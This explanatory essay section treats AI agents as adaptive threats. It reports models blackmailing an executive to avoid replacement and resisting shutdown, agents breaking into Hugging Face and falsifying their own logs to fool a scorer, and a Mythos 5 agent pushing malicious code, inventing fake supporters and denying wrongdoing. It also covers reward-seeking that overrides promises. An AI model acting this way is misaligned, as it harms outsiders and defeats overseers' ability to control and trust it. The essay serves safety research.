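Many companies and governments also make these choices separately. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some to release agents they cannot fully control, for fear of falling behind their rivals. People can prevent the danger because they build AI, but somebody has to persuade those who profit from it.

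### Could people bargain with AI?

People with conflicting aims often trade instead of fighting. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor, Bob, who cares only about his own income. His client pays him, keeps him away from the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. In the formula, good pay raises *S* and the threat of punishment raises *F*. Similar arrangements might work with an AI agent if it valued something people could offer.

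*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) largely rejects the common reply that humans don't trade with ants because they can take whatever they want from the ants. Ants might do useful work in places too small for people, but nobody can explain the job to them. People and AI systems, however, can already talk to each other.

The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage also seems encouraging. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 machine parts or write 100 reports, while a person can make one part or write five reports. The AI system gives up one part for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a part. Both gain if the AI system trades the person half a part for each report, even though the AI system is better at both tasks.

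The law of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, and leaves out theft. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the law did not protect horses from the glue factory once cars arrived. In the example, buying five reports saves the AI system 2.5 parts. If it could make 10 extra parts with the land and energy that keep the person alive for that hour, it would gain more by taking that land and energy. Bargaining therefore looks most promising while AI agents still need people and could easily lose a fight, but it would be a poor defence against an agent that was sure to win.

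### Catastrophe without an opponent

AI could also cause a catastrophe without any agent working against people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misaligned AI from misuse, in which people intend the harm, and from systemic risks, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". For example, a government could supply the goals and strategy for seizing power and use AI only to carry them out, or people could let AI systems make more and more decisions until nobody could take back control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists sudden destruction and a gradual build-up of power among the ways AI systems might take control of the future.

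A misaligned agent would still be an opponent if it arose, but stopping every such agent would not remove all the danger.

### Asteroids and agentic AI compared

DART's engineers could practise on a harmless asteroid. AI developers can practise on weaker systems, but a stronger one may behave differently. According to Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares controlling superintelligence to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where tests can only approximate the real conditions before the craft enters the atmosphere.

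| | Asteroid | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural processes | Companies and governments build it |
| Goals | None | Those that training produces, which may not be what its makers intended |
| Response to defence | None | It may hide, copy itself or change its plans, but people may be able to deter it |
| Warning | Often decades, once astronomers know its orbit | Visible progress in AI, but perhaps no sign of what a particular agent plans |
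| Chance to practise | Yes, on harmless asteroids | Only on weaker systems or in artificial conditions |
| Who profits from the threat | Nobody | The companies that sell it, and the people and governments that use it |

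## Whether AI systems act against those who would stop them

The argument that misaligned agents would seek power came before most of the evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), by Rose Hadshar of the research group AI Impacts, draws on a literature search, a database of examples she built and interviews with six AI researchers, none of them sceptics.

Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them. In one case, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points. Hadshar called the empirical evidence that AI systems seek power "currently weak". A few had done so in very simple artificial settings, but Hadshar knew of no convincing real-world example. Some language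 models had produced text expressing a wish for power, but they might have been copying it from their training data. Hadshar suggested that the models of the time might not pursue goals consistently enough to seek power.

Researchers have since run tests in which models blackmailed people or prevented a shutdown. In July 2026, agents broke into a real company, and another agent tried to trick a real software developer into accepting malicious code.

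An AI system might act against people who would stop it for several reasons. It might have a lasting goal of its own. If so, it should pursue that goal in many settings, even when nobody is scoring it. It might have learned in training to do whatever raises its score, in which case it should stop once it has the score. It might be playing a role in a situation it believes is fictional. If so, it should stop on learning that the victims are real. Or it might have misread its instructions, in which case it should stop when somebody clarifies them.

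### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers put each model in charge of email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, did so in 96% of runs. Other scenarios gave the models a reason to leak company secrets or, in the most extreme case, to let the executive die.

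Anthropic attributed this behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. Models from every developer in the study showed at least some willingness to behave this way. At the time, Anthropic knew of no cases outside testing.

The researchers had deliberately left the model almost no other way to avoid replacement, so role-play is a serious possibility. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might take a scenario with an affair and a deadline for fiction and act out the plot. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in less than 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence against role-play, because a model acting out a story should have blackmailed more often when it thought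 nobody could get hurt. Still, what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a simpler situation in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting each new problem after finishing the last. Partway through, they received a warning that the computer was about to shut down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

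Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were unclear. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have put the problems first. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda repeated the test and stated that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Schlatter's team also found that wording mattered, but firmer instructions reduced the resistance in some models without ending it.

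The DeepMind reply is good, because a strong drive to survive should not disappear when someone adds a sentence to the instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also points out that the test put nobody at risk of serious harm. But unclear instructions cannot explain why some models disobeyed clear ones. Those models may have prioritized finishing the task over obeying the order to stop.

### The comparison with talking apes

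In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research into whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They thought the AI research was repeating an old mistake.

A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and her teachers thought she might have invented a word. But she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could make sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was often copying signs that Nim's teachers had just made.

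Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They say researchers are too quick to credit models with human traits, rely on anecdotes and descriptions of what a model did, and lack a strong theory of what scheming is. Without such a theory, it is hard to say what result would count against a claim of scheming. The team recommended ways to make the research more rigorous and did not propose abandoning it. All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, so the criticism came from people close to the field.

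The critique is persuasive when applied to the blackmail study. The word "blackmail" suggests a wish to survive and a plan to exploit somebody's fear, but the researchers observed only a threatening email. A rate of 96% in one invented story also doesn't show how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. In the shutdown tests, changing the wording exposed a simpler explanation, much as Terrace's videotapes had.

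AISI's own tests gave the sceptics some further support. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a practice program to retrieve a piece of hidden data, known as a flag. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone.

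About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They got into its internal systems, took records from private databases and shared them. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls suspecting beforehand that reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were a garbled account of something ordinary.

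About 95% of the agents involved ran on an OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

The agents mostly wanted to pass the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its practice programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which they had not intended. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags anyway. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

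METR used AI agents to classify the reasons 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined at the busiest time, and most gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
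| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include survival, escape or revenge. METR's staff did not have time to check the labels carefully, but the pattern is consistent with how the agents spent their time.

The task made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. Misread instructions therefore cannot explain the attack. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the practice server. Another called the attack malicious and refused to join. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen login details. METR found that such misgivings very rarely changed what the agents did.

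A learned habit of chasing scores fits better, but it doesn't fully explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, such as by disabling their own practice program to see what would happen. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their own result, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. Whatever the reason, agents that volunteer to end their own runs do not show the strong drive to survive that some people had read into the shutdown tests.

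Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Some of those still running waited for access to return or told the others that their login details no longer worked, though one would expect a determined enemy to act differently. However, the agents that had led the attack had already stopped running by then, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI reported that agents broke into more of its own systems after that date, a period METR did not investigate.

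The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that agents had tested this successfully on a small scale in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But people who investigate an incident rely on the same records, so a false record could mislead them even if the agent didn't intend it to.

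METR's team had only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential material. The inquiry covered only seven questions, which METR and OpenAI had agreed on beforehand. The investigators could not run the main model or study how its behaviour arose in training. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models in the attack and, they noticed, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that such an inquiry should not be called independent. These limits weaken the findings about motive much more than those about conduct, because Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion.

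### The attempt on an open-source project

Later that month, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against outsiders. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

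In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a software developer unconnected to the test for a target. It submitted malicious code to the developer's public project and invented other people to press for its approval. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, claimed to have fixed an innocent mistake and quietly put in a new malicious version, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also considered continuing under a new identity. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

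This agent acted against people who were stopping it. When it met an objection, it hid what it had done and tried again. But it did not attack AISI or try to break out of the isolated computer it was running on.

AISI accepts some of the blame. It had given the agents internet access, turned off the filters against hacking, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected that attack as unsafe. Both points help explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner, but not why they chose to attack. Some of AISI's agents did so even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

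Anthropic judged the model's conduct in the incident to be severe, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

### Telling the model that the victim is real

An obvious explanation for the attack on the developer was that the agent thought it was role-playing. It reasoned that the website hosting the project was probably real, but it called its targets "personas" and treated the people there as part of the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack.

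Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and whether the test allowed it.

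With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Facts about the victim changed the model's answers but not its actions, whereas a direct prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks. What the task allowed seems to have affected the model's actions far more than who would get hurt. This partly supports the DeepMind researchers, since clear instructions made a large difference here too. But misread instructions alone don't explain why the model would attack someone unless a rule explicitly forbade it.

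The model also gave poor reasons for believing that its victim was fictional. For example, it often inferred that the developer was an AI because the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Honest mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. If they are right, the belief that the victim was fictional helped to excuse the attack rather than causing it.

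The replays cannot completely rule out role-play, because they were simulations and a model might have noticed this, whatever it answered. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. It was clear in six models when the researchers asked about harm, but in three when they asked only whether the developer was real.

The researchers tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, including those six. The seventh, a newer Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never attacked in these replays. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised a possible safety test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement is due to better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). By contrast, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* announced in September that OpenAI's newest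 model, GPT-6 Astra, carries out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### How the critique holds up

The objection that the evidence is anecdotal is now much weaker. AISI counted the runs with and without attacks on outsiders, and replayed runs with one kind of information changed at a time to test its effect. The victims, Hugging Face and the developer, were real and had no connection to the tests, and nobody at OpenAI or AISI had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking them.

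Such behaviour had appeared before these incidents. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) described AI systems that cheated on tests although they were aware that users would not want them to. By the summer of 2026, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

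Summerfield and colleagues are still right to warn against reading human motives into the models. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents wrote about fairness, honour and helping their peers, but they may have picked up these words from human writing. An AI system also did most of the classification of their motives. There is no agreed theory for distinguishing a habit of chasing scores from a goal of doing well on tests. The two would look the same until somebody found a situation where they led to different actions.

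The critics could add that most agents behaved well. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them, and 112 of AISI's 122 runs passed without an attack on outsiders. Both incidents also began with agents that had been told to hack something, so they are weak evidence of how an agent that answers customer emails would act. However, the share at OpenAI was low partly because few agents found the others. Of the 533 that had been in contact with others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

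The dispute in the 1970s was over what the apes understood, and their behaviour mattered mainly as evidence of that. The behaviour of AI agents matters in itself, because an agent that escapes human control has done so whether or not it understands how.

### Why the motive may not matter to a defender

AI agents have now taken harmful action against outsiders in pursuit of a goal, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were exceeding their task. Nobody has shown that an AI system is persistently hostile to humans or carries a secret goal of its own from one task to the next. A habit of chasing scores or finishing tasks is the best single explanation of the two incidents. Unclear instructions account for much of the shutdown result, and role-play may have contributed to the blackmail and the attack on the developer.

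A defender can often ignore these distinctions. Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders and replace its stolen login details whether they were hostile to the company or wanted a higher test score. The developer could reject the malicious code without knowing who or what had written it. Carlsmith's argument about power also applies to systems that aren't hostile, because it requires only a goal that power would help to achieve, and a high test score can be such a goal.

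Motive matters more to the people who train a model, because they have to know what to correct. It also affects which defences are worth trying. An agent that mainly wants to complete its task may obey a clear rule, while one with a hostile plan would obey only until it saw a better opportunity. The replays give some support to clear rules, but the prohibition still failed in 3 of 25, or 12%. At that rate, about 84 of 700 agents would attack.

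Agents are harder to predict than asteroids, even when they aren't hostile. The agents' actions at Hugging Face depended on their beliefs about the scorer, which were wrong, so someone who knew exactly how OpenAI scored the test would have seen no reason for the agents to attack anyone.

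## Threats that change in response to the defence

An engineer assessing a dam asks how often strong earthquakes strike, how likely one is to break the dam, and how many people the flood would kill, and then multiplies the answers. This is probabilistic risk assessment, which means estimating risk by giving probabilities to events that people treat as chance. The residual-risk formula for asteroid defence works the same way. The US Department of Homeland Security has applied the method to terrorism, using the formula

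risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

An engineer's risk assessment does not change the probability of an earthquake, but a terrorist may look for targets left unguarded because of the assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this kind of assessment can therefore lead analysts to recommend the wrong defence, even when the defender's estimates are sound.

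### Two attacks and one budget

In the paper's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, plan A or plan B. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can prepare thoroughly for one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or partly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. These preparations limit the damage but do not make the attack less likely to succeed, and the attacker cares only about success.

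Under a conventional assessment, the defender expects plan B, because it is more likely to work, and spends the whole budget guarding against it. This is correct if the attacker has to choose without learning anything more. Guarding against B saves an average of 540,000 lives (60% of 900,000), while splitting the budget saves 480,000 (60% of 800,000).

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and he then uses it. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Guarding only B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but it does nothing against A. Splitting the budget saves

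0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting is now better, although neither plan has become easier and the figures of 30% and 60% were right. The attacker only had to learn something the defender didn't know, and he could do that without seeing the defender's assessment.

The table gives the expected deaths in these two cases and in two others with the same figures.

| What the attacker can do | Guard only B | Split the budget |
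|---|---|---|
| Learn nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Find out whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Find out whether each plan will work, and use A if both will | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| See the defences, and choose the plan likely to kill most people | 300,000 | 120,000 |

Guarding only B is better than splitting the budget in the first case and much worse in the others. A defender who does not know which attacker to expect can choose the option whose worst result is least bad, which here is splitting the budget. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, known as robust optimisation.

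They also suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, but their figures show a fall only in the number of attempts. An attacker who can investigate both plans will find 28% of the time that neither would work, and so will not attack. The chance of a successful attack is 72% whether he can investigate both plans or only B, compared with 60% if he can investigate neither.

The attacker's research does not always matter. If it could only move his estimate for B to 40% or 80%, and his estimate for A to 25% or 35%, B would remain the better plan whatever he learned, and the defender would be right to guard B alone.

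### Forecasts that change what they predict

An attacker who knows the defender's assessment can make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He carries out the third, so whatever order the experts choose, the attacks they consider most likely will not happen.

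A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. An attacker who does not know which attack would work might try the one that the defender's experts rate most likely to succeed. The experts would then appear to have predicted the attack, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have followed that too.

Unlike an asteroid, an attacker can also wait until the defences are weak. Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. A defender who tested the defences on random days would measure an average of 50%. An attacker who waits for a day when the chance is at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time, after an average wait of two days. Waiting for a chance of at least 90% raises the success rate to 95% and the average wait to ten days. The failure rate of the same defences therefore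 depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who had defended using probabilities to assess the risk of terrorism. Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities, whether of an earthquake or a bombing, depend on what people currently know, and that expected losses are a useful first indicator of risk. Much of this is reasonable. Governments have to compare dangers somehow, and Brown and Cox use probabilities throughout their own calculations. They also accept that a defender can model what an attacker might learn. But they object to treating the chance of each attack as a fixed number. In their example, the chance that the attacker tries plan A can be 0%, 30% or 40%, depending only on what he can find out.

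### Concentrating or spreading the defence

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites, assuming that each extra dollar at a site does as much good as the last. The defender should concentrate the money where it reduces expected damage most when the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an opponent.

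Suppose a disaster would kill 100 people at a first site, 80 at a second and 60 at a third, and each million dollars spent at a site would save one person there. The budget is $60 million. If chance determines the site, the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, respectively.

| How the defender spends $60 million | Average deaths if chance picks the site | Deaths if an opponent picks it |
|---|---|---|
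| All on the first site | 56 | 80 |
| $40 million on the first, $20 million on the second | 60 | 60 |
| In proportion to the lives at risk | 64.5 | 75 |

Spreading the defence can still mean giving sites different amounts. In the second row, the third site gets nothing because the others are then no worse. Golany and colleagues point out that many defenders spend in proportion to the risk, which matches neither of the best policies and, in this example, does worse than the second row on both measures.

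Astronomers searched for the largest asteroids first, which made sense because no one controls which asteroids hit Earth. An opponent who did could have switched to smaller ones, most of which astronomers have not yet found.

A defender may not know whether the threat is strategic. In the example, spending everything on the first site is better only if the chance of facing a strategic opponent is below 1 in 6. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied the same question using estimated terrorism losses for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. Planning for a strategic attacker was generally better, even when the attacker was much more likely to be non-strategic than strategic, because wrongly assuming a strategic attacker added little to the losses, while wrongly assuming a non-strategic one could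 add a lot.

That is a reason to plan for AI agents that look for gaps, even though researchers disagree about the agents' motives. But Shan and Zhuang assume that the defender has a complete list of targets and that both sides value each target equally. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a very capable agent could do harm, and spreading money over the known ones would not protect people against the rest.

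### Adaptation without intent

Bacterial populations adapt to antibiotics without any awareness of them. Bacteria multiply quickly and sometimes make errors in copying their genes, so a large population often contains a few that a drug harms less. The drug kills the others and the survivors multiply, which makes the population harder to kill with the next dose.

In 2016, researchers at Harvard Medical School and the Technion in Israel filmed bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. They filled a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 centimetres wide with nutrient jelly and released *E. coli* at both ends. The outermost bands contained no antibiotic. The next bands inwards contained just enough to stop ordinary *E. coli*, and the bands after those contained ten times, a hundred times and a thousand times as much. The bacteria spread to the edge of each band and stopped until a mutant appeared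 that could grow in the next one. Its descendants then spread to the next edge. In less than two weeks, bacteria were growing in the middle of the dish, in a thousand times the dose that had stopped their ancestors.

Natural hazards can change in response to a defence. For example, using a defence against a bacterial disease can increase the share of bacteria that gets past it.

Viruses can adapt to vaccines too, but not all do. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. The measles vaccine has worked since the 1960s, and vaccination wiped out smallpox before the virus became resistant. One reason is that a vaccine prepares the body before infection, so the body can stop the virus while there are few copies of it and few mutants among them. A vaccine also usually trains the immune system to recognise several parts of the virus, all of which would have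 to change for the virus to escape.

Doctors can use the same principle by giving two drugs together. Suppose one bacterium in 10 million can survive the first drug, one in 10 million can survive the second, and the two abilities are unrelated. Among a billion bacteria, about 100 would survive either drug alone, but the chance that even one would survive both is about 1 in 100,000. Giving the same drugs one after the other could fail, because the 100 survivors of the first could grow back to a billion, and about 100 of those would survive the second.

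This protection fails if a single change defeats both drugs. Some bacteria, for example, have pumps in their membranes that push out several kinds of antibiotic.

### Training as selection

An AI system can change in response to a defence in two ways. An agent may change its plans while it works, as a terrorist would. Training may also change the system beforehand, much as an antibiotic changes a population of bacteria, without any planning by the system.

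In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program, produces the scores that shape a model's behaviour. Researchers at Redwood Research describe the result as selection, in which a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. If the grader has a flaw, behaviour that exploits it will spread too.

The comparison with evolution is exact in one respect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait spreads through a model's answers according to the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that people can see in the answers themselves, it reduces to

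change in the trait's average level = covariance of *w* and *s*

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *w* is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain more than answers without it. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and one step makes each of these 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.05, so the share that agrees rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not the grader checked for agreement. If no answers had agreed with the user to begin with, the step could not have selected for agreement.

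Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to solve multiple-choice sums. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The grader rewarded only correct answers, not agreement with the hint. But copying a hint that is right half the time scores twice as well as guessing among four options. When the researchers later supplied wrong hints, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost all of them. The Price equation closely matched the change during training.

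The grader in this experiment could not distinguish answers the model had calculated from answers it had copied from the hint, so training made copying more common. This happened even though the grader never marked a wrong answer as right.

Developers can use the same mathematics to prevent unwanted traits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measuring how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning began, and how much advantage the reward would give it, to predict which behaviours training would amplify. The developers then changed the rewards and added filters to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting. Biologists can rarely change what natural selection favours so directly. But formatting is easy to see, and developers must be able to measure a bad habit before they can predict its spread.

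### Learning to please the grader

A more general habit would be to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. This habit is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves exactly like one trying to help.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate a model's pursuit of its grader's wishes from its pursuit of its users' wishes by changing what it believes about the grader. They generated thousands of false documents, including news articles, company memos and style guides. They trained one copy of a model on documents stating that its grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote in the style it associated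 with the grader, the grader's supposed wishes must have outweighed the users'.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned the intended preference less well than the others.

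They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Results changed much less between versions when the conflict did not involve the grader. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

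In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the job. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the job | Grader said to reward honesty |
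|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The version from late in training kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader valued honesty, and far less often when it believed the opposite. Someone who tested both versions only under the first belief would have judged the late one more trustworthy. A second task, in which the model could falsify official reports, produced the same pattern.

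The increase in siding with the grader was clear in only two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and was smaller and mixed in the others. The versions tested had received no safety training, so a model sold to the public might behave differently. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This could be because Olmo 3 probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, or because of something particular to o3.

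Training would favour a general habit over a collection of tricks because the habit can earn rewards on more kinds of exercise. If 100,000 exercises are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind could earn a reward every time. If they are split evenly among 1,000 kinds, each such trick has only 100 chances to earn one, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards could succeed on all 100,000. This habit resembles the bacterial pump that removes many drugs.

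*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, and reports tests of it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion using a much simpler model, in which enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

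Adding more varied exercises is a standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. This works when the model's trick fails on the new exercises. A model that correctly predicts what every grader will reward will score well on those too, so the added variety would not penalise the habit and might even strengthen it. This prediction comes from theory, and the o3 results do not test it directly, because the researchers compared earlier and later versions from a single run instead of runs with more and less variety.

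An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a habit learned in training can be closely tied to the presence of a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst exercises they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. It refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, as normal versions do, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that they would grade the answer and placing a grader where it could see it. Seeing a grader made the model behave worse because training had linked graders with cheating.

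### Deterrence, bargaining and retraining

People can sometimes influence a threat that responds to them. Brown and Cox note that deterrence has no role in assessing the safety of a dam but can be important in security. A defender might show attackers that the routes they are likely to try have failed in tests, so an attack no longer looks worth the effort. This would not affect an asteroid or a bacterium. It could help against an AI agent, but only if the agent drew the intended conclusion. At Hugging Face, the belief that a scorer would check their work did not deter agents and instead led them to attack.

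Developers could also bargain with agents, for instance by promising full marks to any agent that reports a flaw in its test instead of exploiting it. An agent seeking a high score would have reason to accept if it believed the promise. It would also have reason to report nonexistent flaws, so someone would have to check the reports.

Retraining is a defence available only against AI, and early results are encouraging. OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, and later attempts to train it to behave badly had less effect, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health questions alone also reduced cheating elsewhere. Training can therefore spread good habits beyond the tasks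 in which a model learned them, as it can bad ones.

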